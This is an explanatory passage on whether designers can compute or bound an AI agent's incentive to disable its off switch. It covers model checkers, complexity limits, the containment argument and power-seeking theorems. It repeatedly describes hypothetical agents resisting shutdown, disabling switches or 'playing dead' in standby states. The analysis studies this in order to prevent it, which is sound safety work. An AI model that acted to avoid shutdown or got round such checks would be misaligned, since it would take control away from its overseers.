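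Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave their models even less information. The prompts contained the grid and the available moves but no rewards or rules, and episodes ended after 50 steps. With that limit, an agent that always takes the direct path averages 42 on the hidden score and −4 in actual reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 and −1.64, so it was evidently taking the direct path. According to its transcripts, it did so because it thought the interruption tile was an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the item up. Its score resembles that of an agent that accepts interruption, but is little evidence of what the model would do if it understood the tile.

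### Model checkers

A designer can use an existing probabilistic model checker, which takes a description of an MDP and a question about it and computes the answer over all policies. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main ones. Storm accepts models written in PRISM's language, among others, and has a Python interface, described in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020).

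These tools usually require rewards that are never negative, so the robot's task needs rewriting in terms of costs. Each step costs 1, and a stop by the supervisor costs 50, the value of the goal the robot has missed. A plan's expected cost is then 50 minus its original value. The query is

`R{"cost"}min=? [F "Goal" | "Off"]`

which asks for the lowest expected cost of reaching either Goal or Off. The answer is 8. After the designer deletes the button from the model, the same query gives 29.5, and the difference is the shutdown incentive of 21.5.

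Storm can also return an optimal policy, but it chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) notes. A multi-objective query avoids this problem. Volk and colleagues use one in their tutorial to find the longest expected game among all policies that win a board game at least 60% of the time. A designer could similarly ask for the highest probability of pressing the button among all policies whose expected cost is within ε of the minimum. If the answer is close to zero, no nearly optimal policy is likely to disable the switch.

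The board game in the tutorial has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. Merging states that behave identically removes 95% of the states. Larger models are practical too. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, reports experiments run with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. Each stored transition takes about 16 bytes, so that much memory holds at most a billion transitions. However, the number of states can grow very quickly as the description becomes more detailed.

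Hartmanns and colleagues compared algorithms on 80 problems, each of which at least one algorithm could solve within two minutes. The results for Storm include some wrong answers:

| Method in Storm | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Linear programming with the solver Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |

Ordinary value iteration stops when its estimates have almost stopped changing, which can happen while they are still far from the true values. The robot's estimate for Start, for example, stayed at 20.5 for two sweeps before jumping to 42. In a larger example that Hartmanns and colleagues built to be difficult, the highest probability of reaching a target was 2/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 1/2. They recommend variants that keep both a lower and an upper bound on each value, or exact arithmetic when the model is small enough.

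A third party can also check the answer without trusting the solver. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, extended Storm to produce a certificate along with its result, and wrote a checker that they proved correct in a proof assistant. The idea resembles the constraints in linear programming. To confirm that no plan from Start is worth more than 42, a third party only needs to verify that no action in any of the twelve states yields more than the final value listed for that state, which takes one line of arithmetic per action.

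POWER needs more computation because it averages over many reward functions. Public code for this includes POWERplay, an open-source gridworld toolkit that Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI released in 2022. It draws reward functions at random, solves the environment for each one and averages the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within about 0.01. POWER is useful for comparing environments before anyone has chosen a reward. Once the reward is known, the designer can find the incentive by solving the environment once.

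### If the environment is slightly different

All these calculations assume that the model matches the environment where the agent will run. The stability theorem of Gunter and colleagues, introduced earlier, covers small mismatches. It starts from an (N, ε)-safe environment, in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average from any starting state. This definition already includes the check on nearly optimal policies.

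To compare environments, they use a distance between states. Two states are close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar states afterwards:

d(s, s′) = max over actions of [w × difference in reward + (1 − w) × distance between the next states]

The weight w is between 0 and 1. When moves are random, the last term is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Two environments are within δ of each other if every state in each has a counterpart in the other at a distance of at most δ.

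In these terms, every (N, ε)-safe environment has some δ between 0 and 1 such that any environment less than δ away from it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the nearby environment's non-shutdown states are all more than √δ away from its shutdown states. A small enough δ brings the bounds as close to N and ε as desired.

The condition about other states rules out playing dead. Gunter and colleagues construct an example by adding one state to a safe environment. In the new state, the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of returning it to activity. With δ = 0.001, an agent that keeps choosing this action stays still for about 1,000 steps on average and then resumes activity. The distance between this state and real shutdown shrinks in proportion to δ, so the change to the environment can be arbitrarily small, yet no nearly optimal policy ever reaches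 shutdown.

This example is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the failure is in the off switch rather than in the agent's choice. Every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the look-alike state, so no policy can reach shutdown. But the standby mode described earlier produces the same result while real shutdown is still available. A designer should therefore list every state that resembles shutdown and check whether the agent can leave it.

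Gunter and colleagues also point out limits to the theorem. The permitted change δ may be extremely small, and an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. An agent can also easily satisfy the definition without being safe in any ordinary sense. For example, if every step carries a 1/N chance of accidental shutdown, any agent shuts down within N steps on average.

Measuring the distance between two environments also takes a lot of computation. For two models the size of the board game, with random moves, the worst-case formula that Gunter and colleagues cite gives around 10²³ operations, before multiplying by the number of actions. One sweep of value iteration over such a model involves only about 45,000 transitions. A designer who knows exactly how the environment has changed should therefore solve the new environment directly. The theorem is more useful when the designer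 knows only that the change is small.

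## When the calculation cannot be done

The warehouse robot had twelve states and could always observe which one it was in, and its designer knew the chance of a stop at the checkpoint. If a robot has far more states, can't always observe its current one, or faces an unknown chance of being stopped, its designer may be unable to find the shutdown incentive, even if the reward code is three lines long.

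The calculation may take too much computing even when the designer has every fact it needs. This happens when a big warehouse has too many states to list, or when a robot with a poor camera does not know which state it is in. In other cases the designer lacks the facts. Nobody may know how often the supervisor will stop the robot, or what the supervisor will do after finding out that robots disable their switches, and a faster computer cannot supply that information.

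### Too many states to list

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. These problems form the class P. Solving an MDP is in P when the input lists every state, move, probability and reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that it is also among the hardest problems in P, so spreading the work over many processors most likely cannot make it dramatically faster.

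Designers of large systems seldom write such a list. They write a compact description using variables and rules for how each variable changes. A warehouse with 300 doors needs 300 yes-or-no variables and perhaps a few pages of rules, but every combination of open and closed doors is a separate state, so each extra door doubles the number of states.

| Yes-or-no variables | States | One sweep of value iteration at a billion states per second |
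|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | About a billion | About a second |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |
| 300 | About 10⁹⁰ | About 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Memory runs out early too. With 30 variables, even one transition per state would fill the 16 GB that Hartmanns and colleagues used.

No polynomial-time method can solve every compactly described MDP, even if it avoids listing the states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some plan in such an MDP reaches a goal with at least a given probability. This means the problem is among the hardest of those that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in the length of the input. Some problems in that class provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so the hardest ones cannot be either.

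The result also covers discounted reward, because one can turn a reward problem into a goal problem. The conversion rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ends the run at each step with probability 1 − γ. A run that ends counts as a success with probability equal to that step's reward. A plan's chance of success is then 1 − γ times its discounted reward, so the best plan is the same in both problems.

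Littman and colleagues point out that compact problems may need a discount rate extremely close to 1 for the two forms to be equally hard. With an ordinary discount rate, distant rewards hardly matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 adds at most 0.01 to the value. A designer who accepts that error needs to look only 917 steps ahead, and the problem is PSPACE-complete instead when plans have limited length. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem.

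Randomness is not the main source of the difficulty. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that planning from a compact description is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a fixed outcome. It remains NP-complete when each action has only one precondition and one effect. (NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, though it may be hard to find.)

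A very long horizon can make even a listed MDP hard to solve. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, but value iteration needs a billion sweeps to reach it. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) shows that finding the optimal action for a horizon written in digits is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, so no general shortcut exists.

The EXPTIME result for compact MDPs and the undecidability results for agents that cannot see the state do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI system disproved in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time. Researchers had used it in hundreds of papers to estimate how slow the best algorithms must be. The system's algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it does not settle whether P equals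 NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports OpenAI's caution that practical improvements will take much more research.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that depend on the state, rather than seeing the state itself. It has to act on what it has observed so far.

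Suppose a supervisor at the checkpoint would always stop the robot, but the robot does not know whether one is there. It puts the chance at 4%, and disabling its switch gives a higher expected reward only if the chance is above 4.3%. Before setting off, it checks once with a camera that is right 80% of the time. If the camera shows a supervisor, the chance rises to 14% and the robot disables its switch. If the camera shows nobody, the chance falls to 1% and the robot takes the direct route. Even a designer who knows the reward, the layout and the robot's starting estimate cannot predict its action without knowing what the camera showed.

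When an agent cannot observe the full state, its policy needs an action for every history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and 10³⁰ after 100. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the input lists every state. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited computing in advance, so the limit applies to the agent as well as the designer.

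With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) credits Madani and colleagues with proving that no algorithm can compute, or even approximate, the best long-run average reward of every POMDP. The shutdown theorem concerns agents that maximise this average.

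Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the discounted problem is undecidable too. This matters less to a designer, who can again stop after 917 steps and know the value to within 0.01, or continue for more precision. Adding steps eventually reveals the sign of the shutdown incentive unless the incentive is exactly zero, in which case the designer would keep adding steps forever. The practical problem is the amount of computation, because two possible observations per step give about 10²⁷⁶ histories over 917 steps.

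Recent work has found some easier kinds of hidden-state problem. If the agent has some chance of seeing the true state at every step, approximating the best long-run average is EXPTIME-complete, according to *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. An algorithm therefore exists, but it is slow. Bovy and colleagues found that for runs with a limited number of steps, the problem drops to NP-complete if each observation reveals either the exact state or nothing. A history then reduces to the last state the agent saw and its actions since.

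*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers environments where the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. In these environments, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to any desired precision. The robot with the camera is an example, because the supervisor is either there for the whole run or not there at all. A designer could choose sensors that put the robot in one of these easier classes, although better sensors may also help the robot find a way to bypass its switch.

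### Dynamics that nobody knows

The calculation for the robot depended on one fact about people, the chance p that a supervisor stops it, which the designer has to measure. If robots make 69 runs and nobody stops any of them, the designer can conclude from a standard test, at the 95% confidence level, that p is below the threshold of 4.3%.

That inference assumes people keep behaving as they did. Suppose the supervisors learn that robots use the button and start guarding it, and they switch off a robot with probability q as soon as it steps there. Going for the button is then worth 42 − 43q. The direct route is worth 20.5 when the chance of a stop is 50%, so the robot leaves the button alone once q is above 1/2. Whether this reward function favours disabling the switch now depends on how people react to robots that disable it.

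Designers often treat other people or programs as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this is exact as long as their behaviour stays fixed, but fails when they are learning. Transition probabilities that describe how supervisors behaved last month may be wrong next month, possibly because of the robot's own behaviour.

If the designer can list some candidate environments, part of the problem can again be solved by computation. If the agent will know which environment it is in, the designer can solve each candidate separately, so ten candidates take about ten times as long as one. If the agent will not know, finding a single policy that does as well as possible in the worst candidate is much harder. Bovy and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps, even when the agent sees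 every state.

The designer may instead know each probability only to within a range. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that planning for the worst case is equivalent to playing a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities. The paper proves that solving this game is at least as hard as solving a well-known class of games for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. All these methods depend on the true environment being on the list or within the ranges.

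For a planning agent, it also matters whose model the designer uses. The robot chooses its route using its own model of the warehouse. If p is 1% in that model, the robot takes the direct route, even if supervisors actually stop half of all robots. A designer who can read the agent's model as well as its reward can therefore work out what it will try to do without knowing the true dynamics. The designer needs the true dynamics to predict what will actually happen, or what the agent will do after it has corrected its model from experience.

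### Solved and unsolved games

In board games such as chess, everything is known except the optimal way to play. The entire reward function for chess is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and we can assume that the opponent replies as well as possible.

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes several degrees of solving a game. In an ultra-weakly solved game, we know the result of perfect play from the starting position but may not know how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the start. A strong solution gives a strategy for every position that can arise, including positions that follow a mistake.

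| Game | Number of positions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly solved in 2007, a draw |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Weakly solved in 2023, a draw |
| Chess with seven pieces | About 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Strongly solved |
| Chess with eight pieces | About 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Partly solved |
| Chess from the start | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Unsolved |

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues began trying to solve checkers in 1989 and finished 18 years later. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa used a supercomputer to examine about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or about one in every 6.5 billion in the game. At the search speed he reports, this would have taken one 3 GHz processor core more than 1,300 years. A proof that a player can secure a draw needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the search can ignore the player's other moves.

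Takizawa found that much of his program's computing went into positions that looked hopelessly one-sided, even though the program could quickly estimate who was ahead. Skipping those positions would have left him without a proof. A designer who checks only the states that look risky likewise has no proof that the others are safe.

Chess, which starts with 32 pieces, is still too large to solve. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 TiB of new tables for eight-piece endings in which two opposing pawns block each other's path. These tables cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice, but only 1.3% of all the legal ones. At the same density, a complete set would take up about 4,800 TiB, and Lichess writes that full tables are "not on the horizon". Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between top engines end in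 draws, so perfect play probably leads to a draw, though this has not been proven.

A designer who cannot compute the optimal policy should not assume that the agent will perform badly, because the agent may come close to the optimum in ways the designer did not foresee. Chess engines were beating the best human players long before anyone had solved checkers, a simpler game.

### An agent that no computer can run

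A single equation completely defines AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that can never observe its own death. AIXI assumes that some unknown computer program generates its observations and rewards. It considers every program that fits what it has seen so far, and gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

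The definition is complete, but no computer can carry it out. Finding the programs that fit the observations requires running them. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Hutter also defined a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Choosing one action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, so even a limit of 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ × t steps.

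We can sometimes prove a general fact about an agent's choices without being able to calculate any of them. For example, researchers have proved results about AIXI's behavior, including one by Martin and colleagues about the risks it survives.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Rice's theorem (1953) seems to threaten even this. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. "Never disables its off switch" is such a property.

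The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, if a robot's code only outputs "left", anyone who reads the code can see that the robot will never press a button on the right. A checker that labels each program "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" can also be useful, because the designer can refuse to run any program labeled "don't know".

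Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A program with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ configurations, so in principle we could run it until one repeats and see everything it will ever do. In practice, the run could take too long to finish, since even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ configurations.

Designers cannot prove how some programs will behave. For example, a robot could work through all the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics and disable its off switch if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the robot will never disable the switch, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from those axioms. The designer can avoid the problem by writing a different program.

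*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. For any program T, one can build an agent that runs T and then harms people if T finishes. The agent does harm if and only if T finishes. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent will do harm could therefore also tell whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

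The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on what the agent might be. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. A planner with a fixed model and a fixed search need not contain such a program. An agent that can write and run its own code comes much closer to meeting this assumption, and checking its original program may reveal little about the code it writes later.

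*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, clarifies that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. This seems right, because designers do not have to judge every possible agent and can choose to build one that they are able to check.

### Studying the planner instead of the optimum

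An agent on real hardware faces the same computational limits as its designer. If nobody can compute the optimal policy, the agent will not follow it. It will follow whatever policy its search finds in the time available, and the designer can study that search directly.

The simplest way to find out what the agent will do is to run the planner. If the planner involves no randomness, running the same code on the same inputs, with the same limit on computing, shows exactly what the agent will do in that situation. However, this covers only the situations the designer tries, and the warehouse robot's choice could depend on where it started.

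Testing with a shallower planning depth can also miss behavior that appears when the agent plans further ahead. The warehouse robot needs to plan eight steps ahead to choose the button. If the designer tests it at seven steps and then installs a faster processor, the robot may plan far enough to choose the button, even though it didn't during testing.

An agent that searches only a few steps ahead can still take later consequences into account. Modern chess engines search a limited number of moves and then use a neural network to evaluate the resulting position, and that evaluation reflects what usually happens much later in the game. A robot with similarly accurate estimates needs to search only one step ahead. It estimates a value of 43 for the button and 41 for the first square of the direct route, so it steps onto the button.

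The designer's task is also harder than the agent's in one respect, because the agent needs to find only one plan that gets around its off switch, while the designer has to show that the agent will find none. The designer's own failure to find such a plan is weak evidence of safety if the agent searches harder than the designer did.

It helps to limit the size of the agent's policy. Littman and colleagues considered policies in the form of small controllers, whose size is at most polynomial in the length of the environment's description. For environments with hidden states, they compare the difficulty of finding a good enough small policy with that of finding any good enough policy:

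| Description | Number of steps | Small policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of states | Limited | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | Limited | NPᴾᴾ-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Full list of states | Unlimited | NP-complete | Undecidable |
| Compact | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

NPᴾᴾ contains the problems one can solve by guessing a plan and checking it with a probability calculation. EXPSPACE contains those one can solve with an exponential amount of memory. All the problems in the column for small policies are decidable, and Littman and colleagues had some hope of good practical methods for the NPᴾᴾ-complete one. But small policies are not always easier to find. When the agent can see every state and the designer has a full list of them, requiring a fixed sequence of actions raises the problem from P to NP-complete.

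### Restricting the environment and bounding the answer

Worst-case results describe the hardest environments a format can express, and a particular environment may be far easier. If 290 of the 300 doors lead to rooms the robot has no reason to enter, and don't affect anything else, the designer can drop them, leaving 10 doors and 1,024 combinations. If a system consists of 300 machines that don't affect one another, and its reward is the sum of theirs, the designer can solve 300 small problems instead of one enormous one.

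A designer can also restrict what the agent is able to do. A chess engine's model contains only moves on the board, so the engine never considers a plan that includes tampering with its power supply. We know that the best move in any position involves no such tampering, even though nobody has solved chess. This guarantee holds only while the engine's output is limited to chess moves, and would no longer hold if the engine were given a web browser and a model of the world that includes its own power supply.

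The designer can also shorten the task. If an agent has four actions with fixed outcomes at each step, there are about a million sequences to check for a run of 10 steps and about a trillion for a run of 20. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since people want agents for long tasks in open-ended surroundings.

When the environment has to stay large, the designer may still be able to show which of two values is higher without computing either exactly. Suppose the robot's warehouse has 300 doors that open and close unpredictably, and the shortest route over the button takes 40 steps in the best case, when every door is open. Disabling the switch is then worth at most 50 − 40 = 10.

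The worst case for the direct route is that every door that can close is closed. If the robot can still reach the goal in 12 steps, and has a 50% chance of being stopped along the way, this route is worth at least ½ × (50 − 12) − ½ × 12 = 13. The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch alone, whichever doors close. The designer can establish this with two searches for a shortest route on a floor plan, instead of solving a problem with 10⁹⁰ states.

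If the button route took only 35 steps in the best case, disabling the switch could be worth as much as 15, and these bounds would not show which option is worth more. The designer would need to add detail, for example by tracking the few doors that affect the button route most. Such bounds work best when the two options differ widely in value, so a designer can make the check easier by choosing rewards that leave a large gap.

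### Verifying an agent against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose making checks like these the basis of AI safety. Developers would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or give a bound on the chance that it does not.

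A designer who knows the reward function does not need to find the optimal policy to check that the agent's behaviour stays within certain limits. If the environment is given as a full list of states, checking a fixed policy means solving a set of linear equations. This can also be hard in large environments. Littman and colleagues proved that when the environment is described compactly, even working out how likely a fixed sequence of actions is to succeed is PP-complete, which makes it about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

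AI has made proofs much easier to write. OpenAI's system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026, and by the next day OpenAI had verified the disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A designer who needs a long and tedious proof about an agent can now expect an AI system to write much of it. The designer does not need to trust that system, because the proof checker will reject any step that does not follow.

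The checker confirms only the statement that someone has written in its language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Such a mismatch causes confusion in mathematics, but with an AI agent it could mean that the proof is about a different agent or a different warehouse.

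If the designer's world model leaves out the button, the theorem "no policy disables the off switch" is true in that model, and a computer can check its proof instantly. But if the real robot learns about the button from experience, it may still use it. Better methods for writing or checking proofs would not expose the omission, because the proof contains no error.

The designer has to find such mistakes by comparing the model with the warehouse. The designer can measure corridors and count buttons fairly easily, but predicting how supervisors will react to a robot they have not yet met is much harder. To allow for this uncertainty, the designer can use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the chance of a stop lies anywhere between 0 and 4%, the designer can still prove that an optimal robot leaves its switch alone. If the range has to extend to 10% to be sure of including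 the true probability, the designer can't prove this, because it is false for some probabilities in the range.

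## Using the theorems as evidence when the optimal behaviour is unknown

The designer of the robot in the warehouse with 300 doors can read every line of its reward code and still not know whether optimal behaviour includes disabling the off switch. The code, the floor plan and the discount rate determine the answer, but nobody can finish the calculation. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, which means being unsure about something that follows from what one knows.

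People often use proportions to deal with logical uncertainty. For example, nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, but one in ten is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it is a 7, even though the digit is fixed. The last digit of the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number is also fixed, but the chance that it is a 7 is about one in four, because every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

A designer could treat the orbit of a known reward function R in the same way. Suppose that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least 99% of the permutations of R, and the designer can't work out whether R is one of them. Perhaps the designer should then be 99% confident that avoiding shutdown is optimal for R. The permutations don't affect how the agent behaves, but they could still bear on what the designer should believe. How confident the designer should be depends on whether they know anything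 about R that works like the rule about primes.

### The case for treating the reward as typical

Turner and Tadepalli come close to this argument. They present their results as a way to reason about what most settings of a decision procedure favour when computing the decision for any one setting is impractical. Turner makes the same point about Pac-Man in his thesis. Most reward functions on the game's states have no pattern, so their optimal policies would be very hard to find, but we know that most of these reward functions favour staying alive. Turner writes that it "may be the case" that only one in a million makes it optimal to die at once. If so, a designer who treated the reward as typical would be 99.9999% confident that Pac-Man should avoid the ghost.

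In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals. His agents maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. He models ignorance by drawing the utilities at random under three conditions: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. The first condition is the symmetry that the orbit count relies on.

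In this model, an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If one option gives the agent every lottery that another option gives, plus at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. This holds for any distribution of agents that meets the three conditions, so the distribution need not be uniform.

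Chess provides some experimental support. Beal and Smith tested an engine that scored positions at random and found that it played better the further ahead it searched. A position with more available moves leads to more random scores, so its best score is probably higher, and the engine therefore tended to keep its pieces mobile.

Neither Turner nor Tarsney recommends assuming that a real reward function is typical. Turner writes that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power "in the absence of prior information", and adds that we do have such information about the rewards people design. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI agents as random, and that those agents could turn out to be predictably averse to seeking power.

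### What the designer learns from the code

A single number from the code can change the estimate greatly. Suppose an agent can stay at Shutdown or at any of k other states, and each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Before reading the code, the designer should give Shutdown a 1/(k + 1) chance of having the highest reward. If the code shows that Shutdown's reward is r, the chance becomes rᵏ. With three other states, the chance starts at 25%, then falls to 12.5% if r is 0.5 or rises to 73% if r is 0.9. With a million other states, it rises from about one in a million to 37% if r is 0.999999 and to 100% if r is 1.

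People who write reward functions often choose extreme values on purpose, and setting the reward for Shutdown to exactly 1 would take one line of code, so such a reward would not be surprising.

Turner and Tadepalli allow for this kind of knowledge by letting the user of the theorem specify which reward functions are plausible. The count then covers only the plausible members of an orbit. The theorem applies only if the permutations turn every plausible function that favours shutdown into plausible functions that favour avoiding it.

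If the designer knows R exactly, the plausible set contains only R. There is no other function to swap it with, so the condition can hold only if R does not favour shutdown. To check this, the designer would have to solve the problem the theorem was supposed to help avoid. The theorem is useful only if the designer sets aside some knowledge of R and counts over a larger set of functions that resemble it. The result then depends on which features of R the designer requires those functions to share.

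### Rewards built from features

One natural choice is to keep the form of the code and vary its numbers. Reward code usually multiplies each of a few features of a state by a weight, so there are far fewer numbers to permute than if every state had its own reward.

Suppose an agent can leave Start for a blank state on the left, which leads to a triangle, or for a blank state on the right, which leads to a circle and a star. It can stay at any of these five states and it maximises average reward. If each state has its own reward, there are two places to stay on the left and three on the right. The right side contains one full copy of the left side, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of every orbit favours going right, counting ties. (If all five rewards differ, the true share is three-fifths.)

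Now suppose the code uses only the shape, with one weight each for the triangle, the circle and the star, and 0 for a blank state. The triangle is on the left and the other two shapes are on the right, so the guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, going right is better in four of the six arrangements.

Features can also lower the share. In the eight-state graph, at least three-quarters of every orbit favours avoiding Shutdown. Code that checks only whether the agent has shut down has one weight for Shutdown and another for all other states. Swapping the two weights reverses the optimal choice, so the guaranteed share falls to one half.

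Turner analyses a larger case, Montezuma's Revenge, the adventure game from earlier, with an agent that cares only about the state of the game after 1,000 steps. If the reward could assign any value to each final screen, a huge majority of each orbit would favour leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. He then considers a reward that depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent is carrying. The only item in the first room is a key, so the guaranteed majority falls to three to one.

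Part of that guarantee comes from how the agent breaks ties. If all four weights are negative, the agent does best by carrying nothing, which it can do in any room. Turner assumes the agent picks at random among the equally good final screens, and most of those are outside the first room.

With other features, the theorem does not apply. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0). It can go left and stay at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), or go right and stay at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides have the same layout, so if every state had its own reward, each orbit would split evenly. But if the reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates and a and b are weights, going right is better exactly when 2a + b is positive.

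| Weights (in either order) | First number as a | Second number as a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Right | Right |
| 3 and −1 | Right | Right |
| 1 and −1 | Right | Left |
| −3 and 1 | Left | Left |
| −1 and −1 | Left | Left |

In some orbits every member favours right, and in others every member favours left, so the designer has no general tendency to rely on. But anyone who reads the two weights can find the answer by adding them.

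The signs of the weights matter in less artificial cases too. Suppose an agent in a mining game gets a reward after two days for the iron and coal in its chests, which are empty at the start. If either weight is positive, the agent has to stay alive and dig. If both are negative, its best result is empty chests, which it can get whether it survives or dies on the first day. Swapping two negative weights leaves both negative, so no member of this orbit favours survival, even though a living agent can reach far more states than a dead one.

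The designer still needs to know the game, in addition to the signs of the weights. An agent that has negative weights and starts with full chests has to survive long enough to empty them. If a rival could refill them, the agent might have a reason to attack the rival first.

### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that adding harmless states can reverse the count. He replaces the single Shutdown state in the eight-state graph with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

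If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem that favoured the rooms over Shutdown then favours Dreamland over the rooms at every discount rate. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states where the agent can stay, and all the rewards differ. Outside it, the agent can keep returning to only four states: L1, L2, R1 and R2. In 96% of arrangements of these 100 rewards, the highest is in Dreamland, so entering Dreamland is average-optimal.

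Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two possible replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply, but he points out that defenders who make it must give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. If a hundred similar states should count as one, we can infer little from the fact that Shutdown is only one state.

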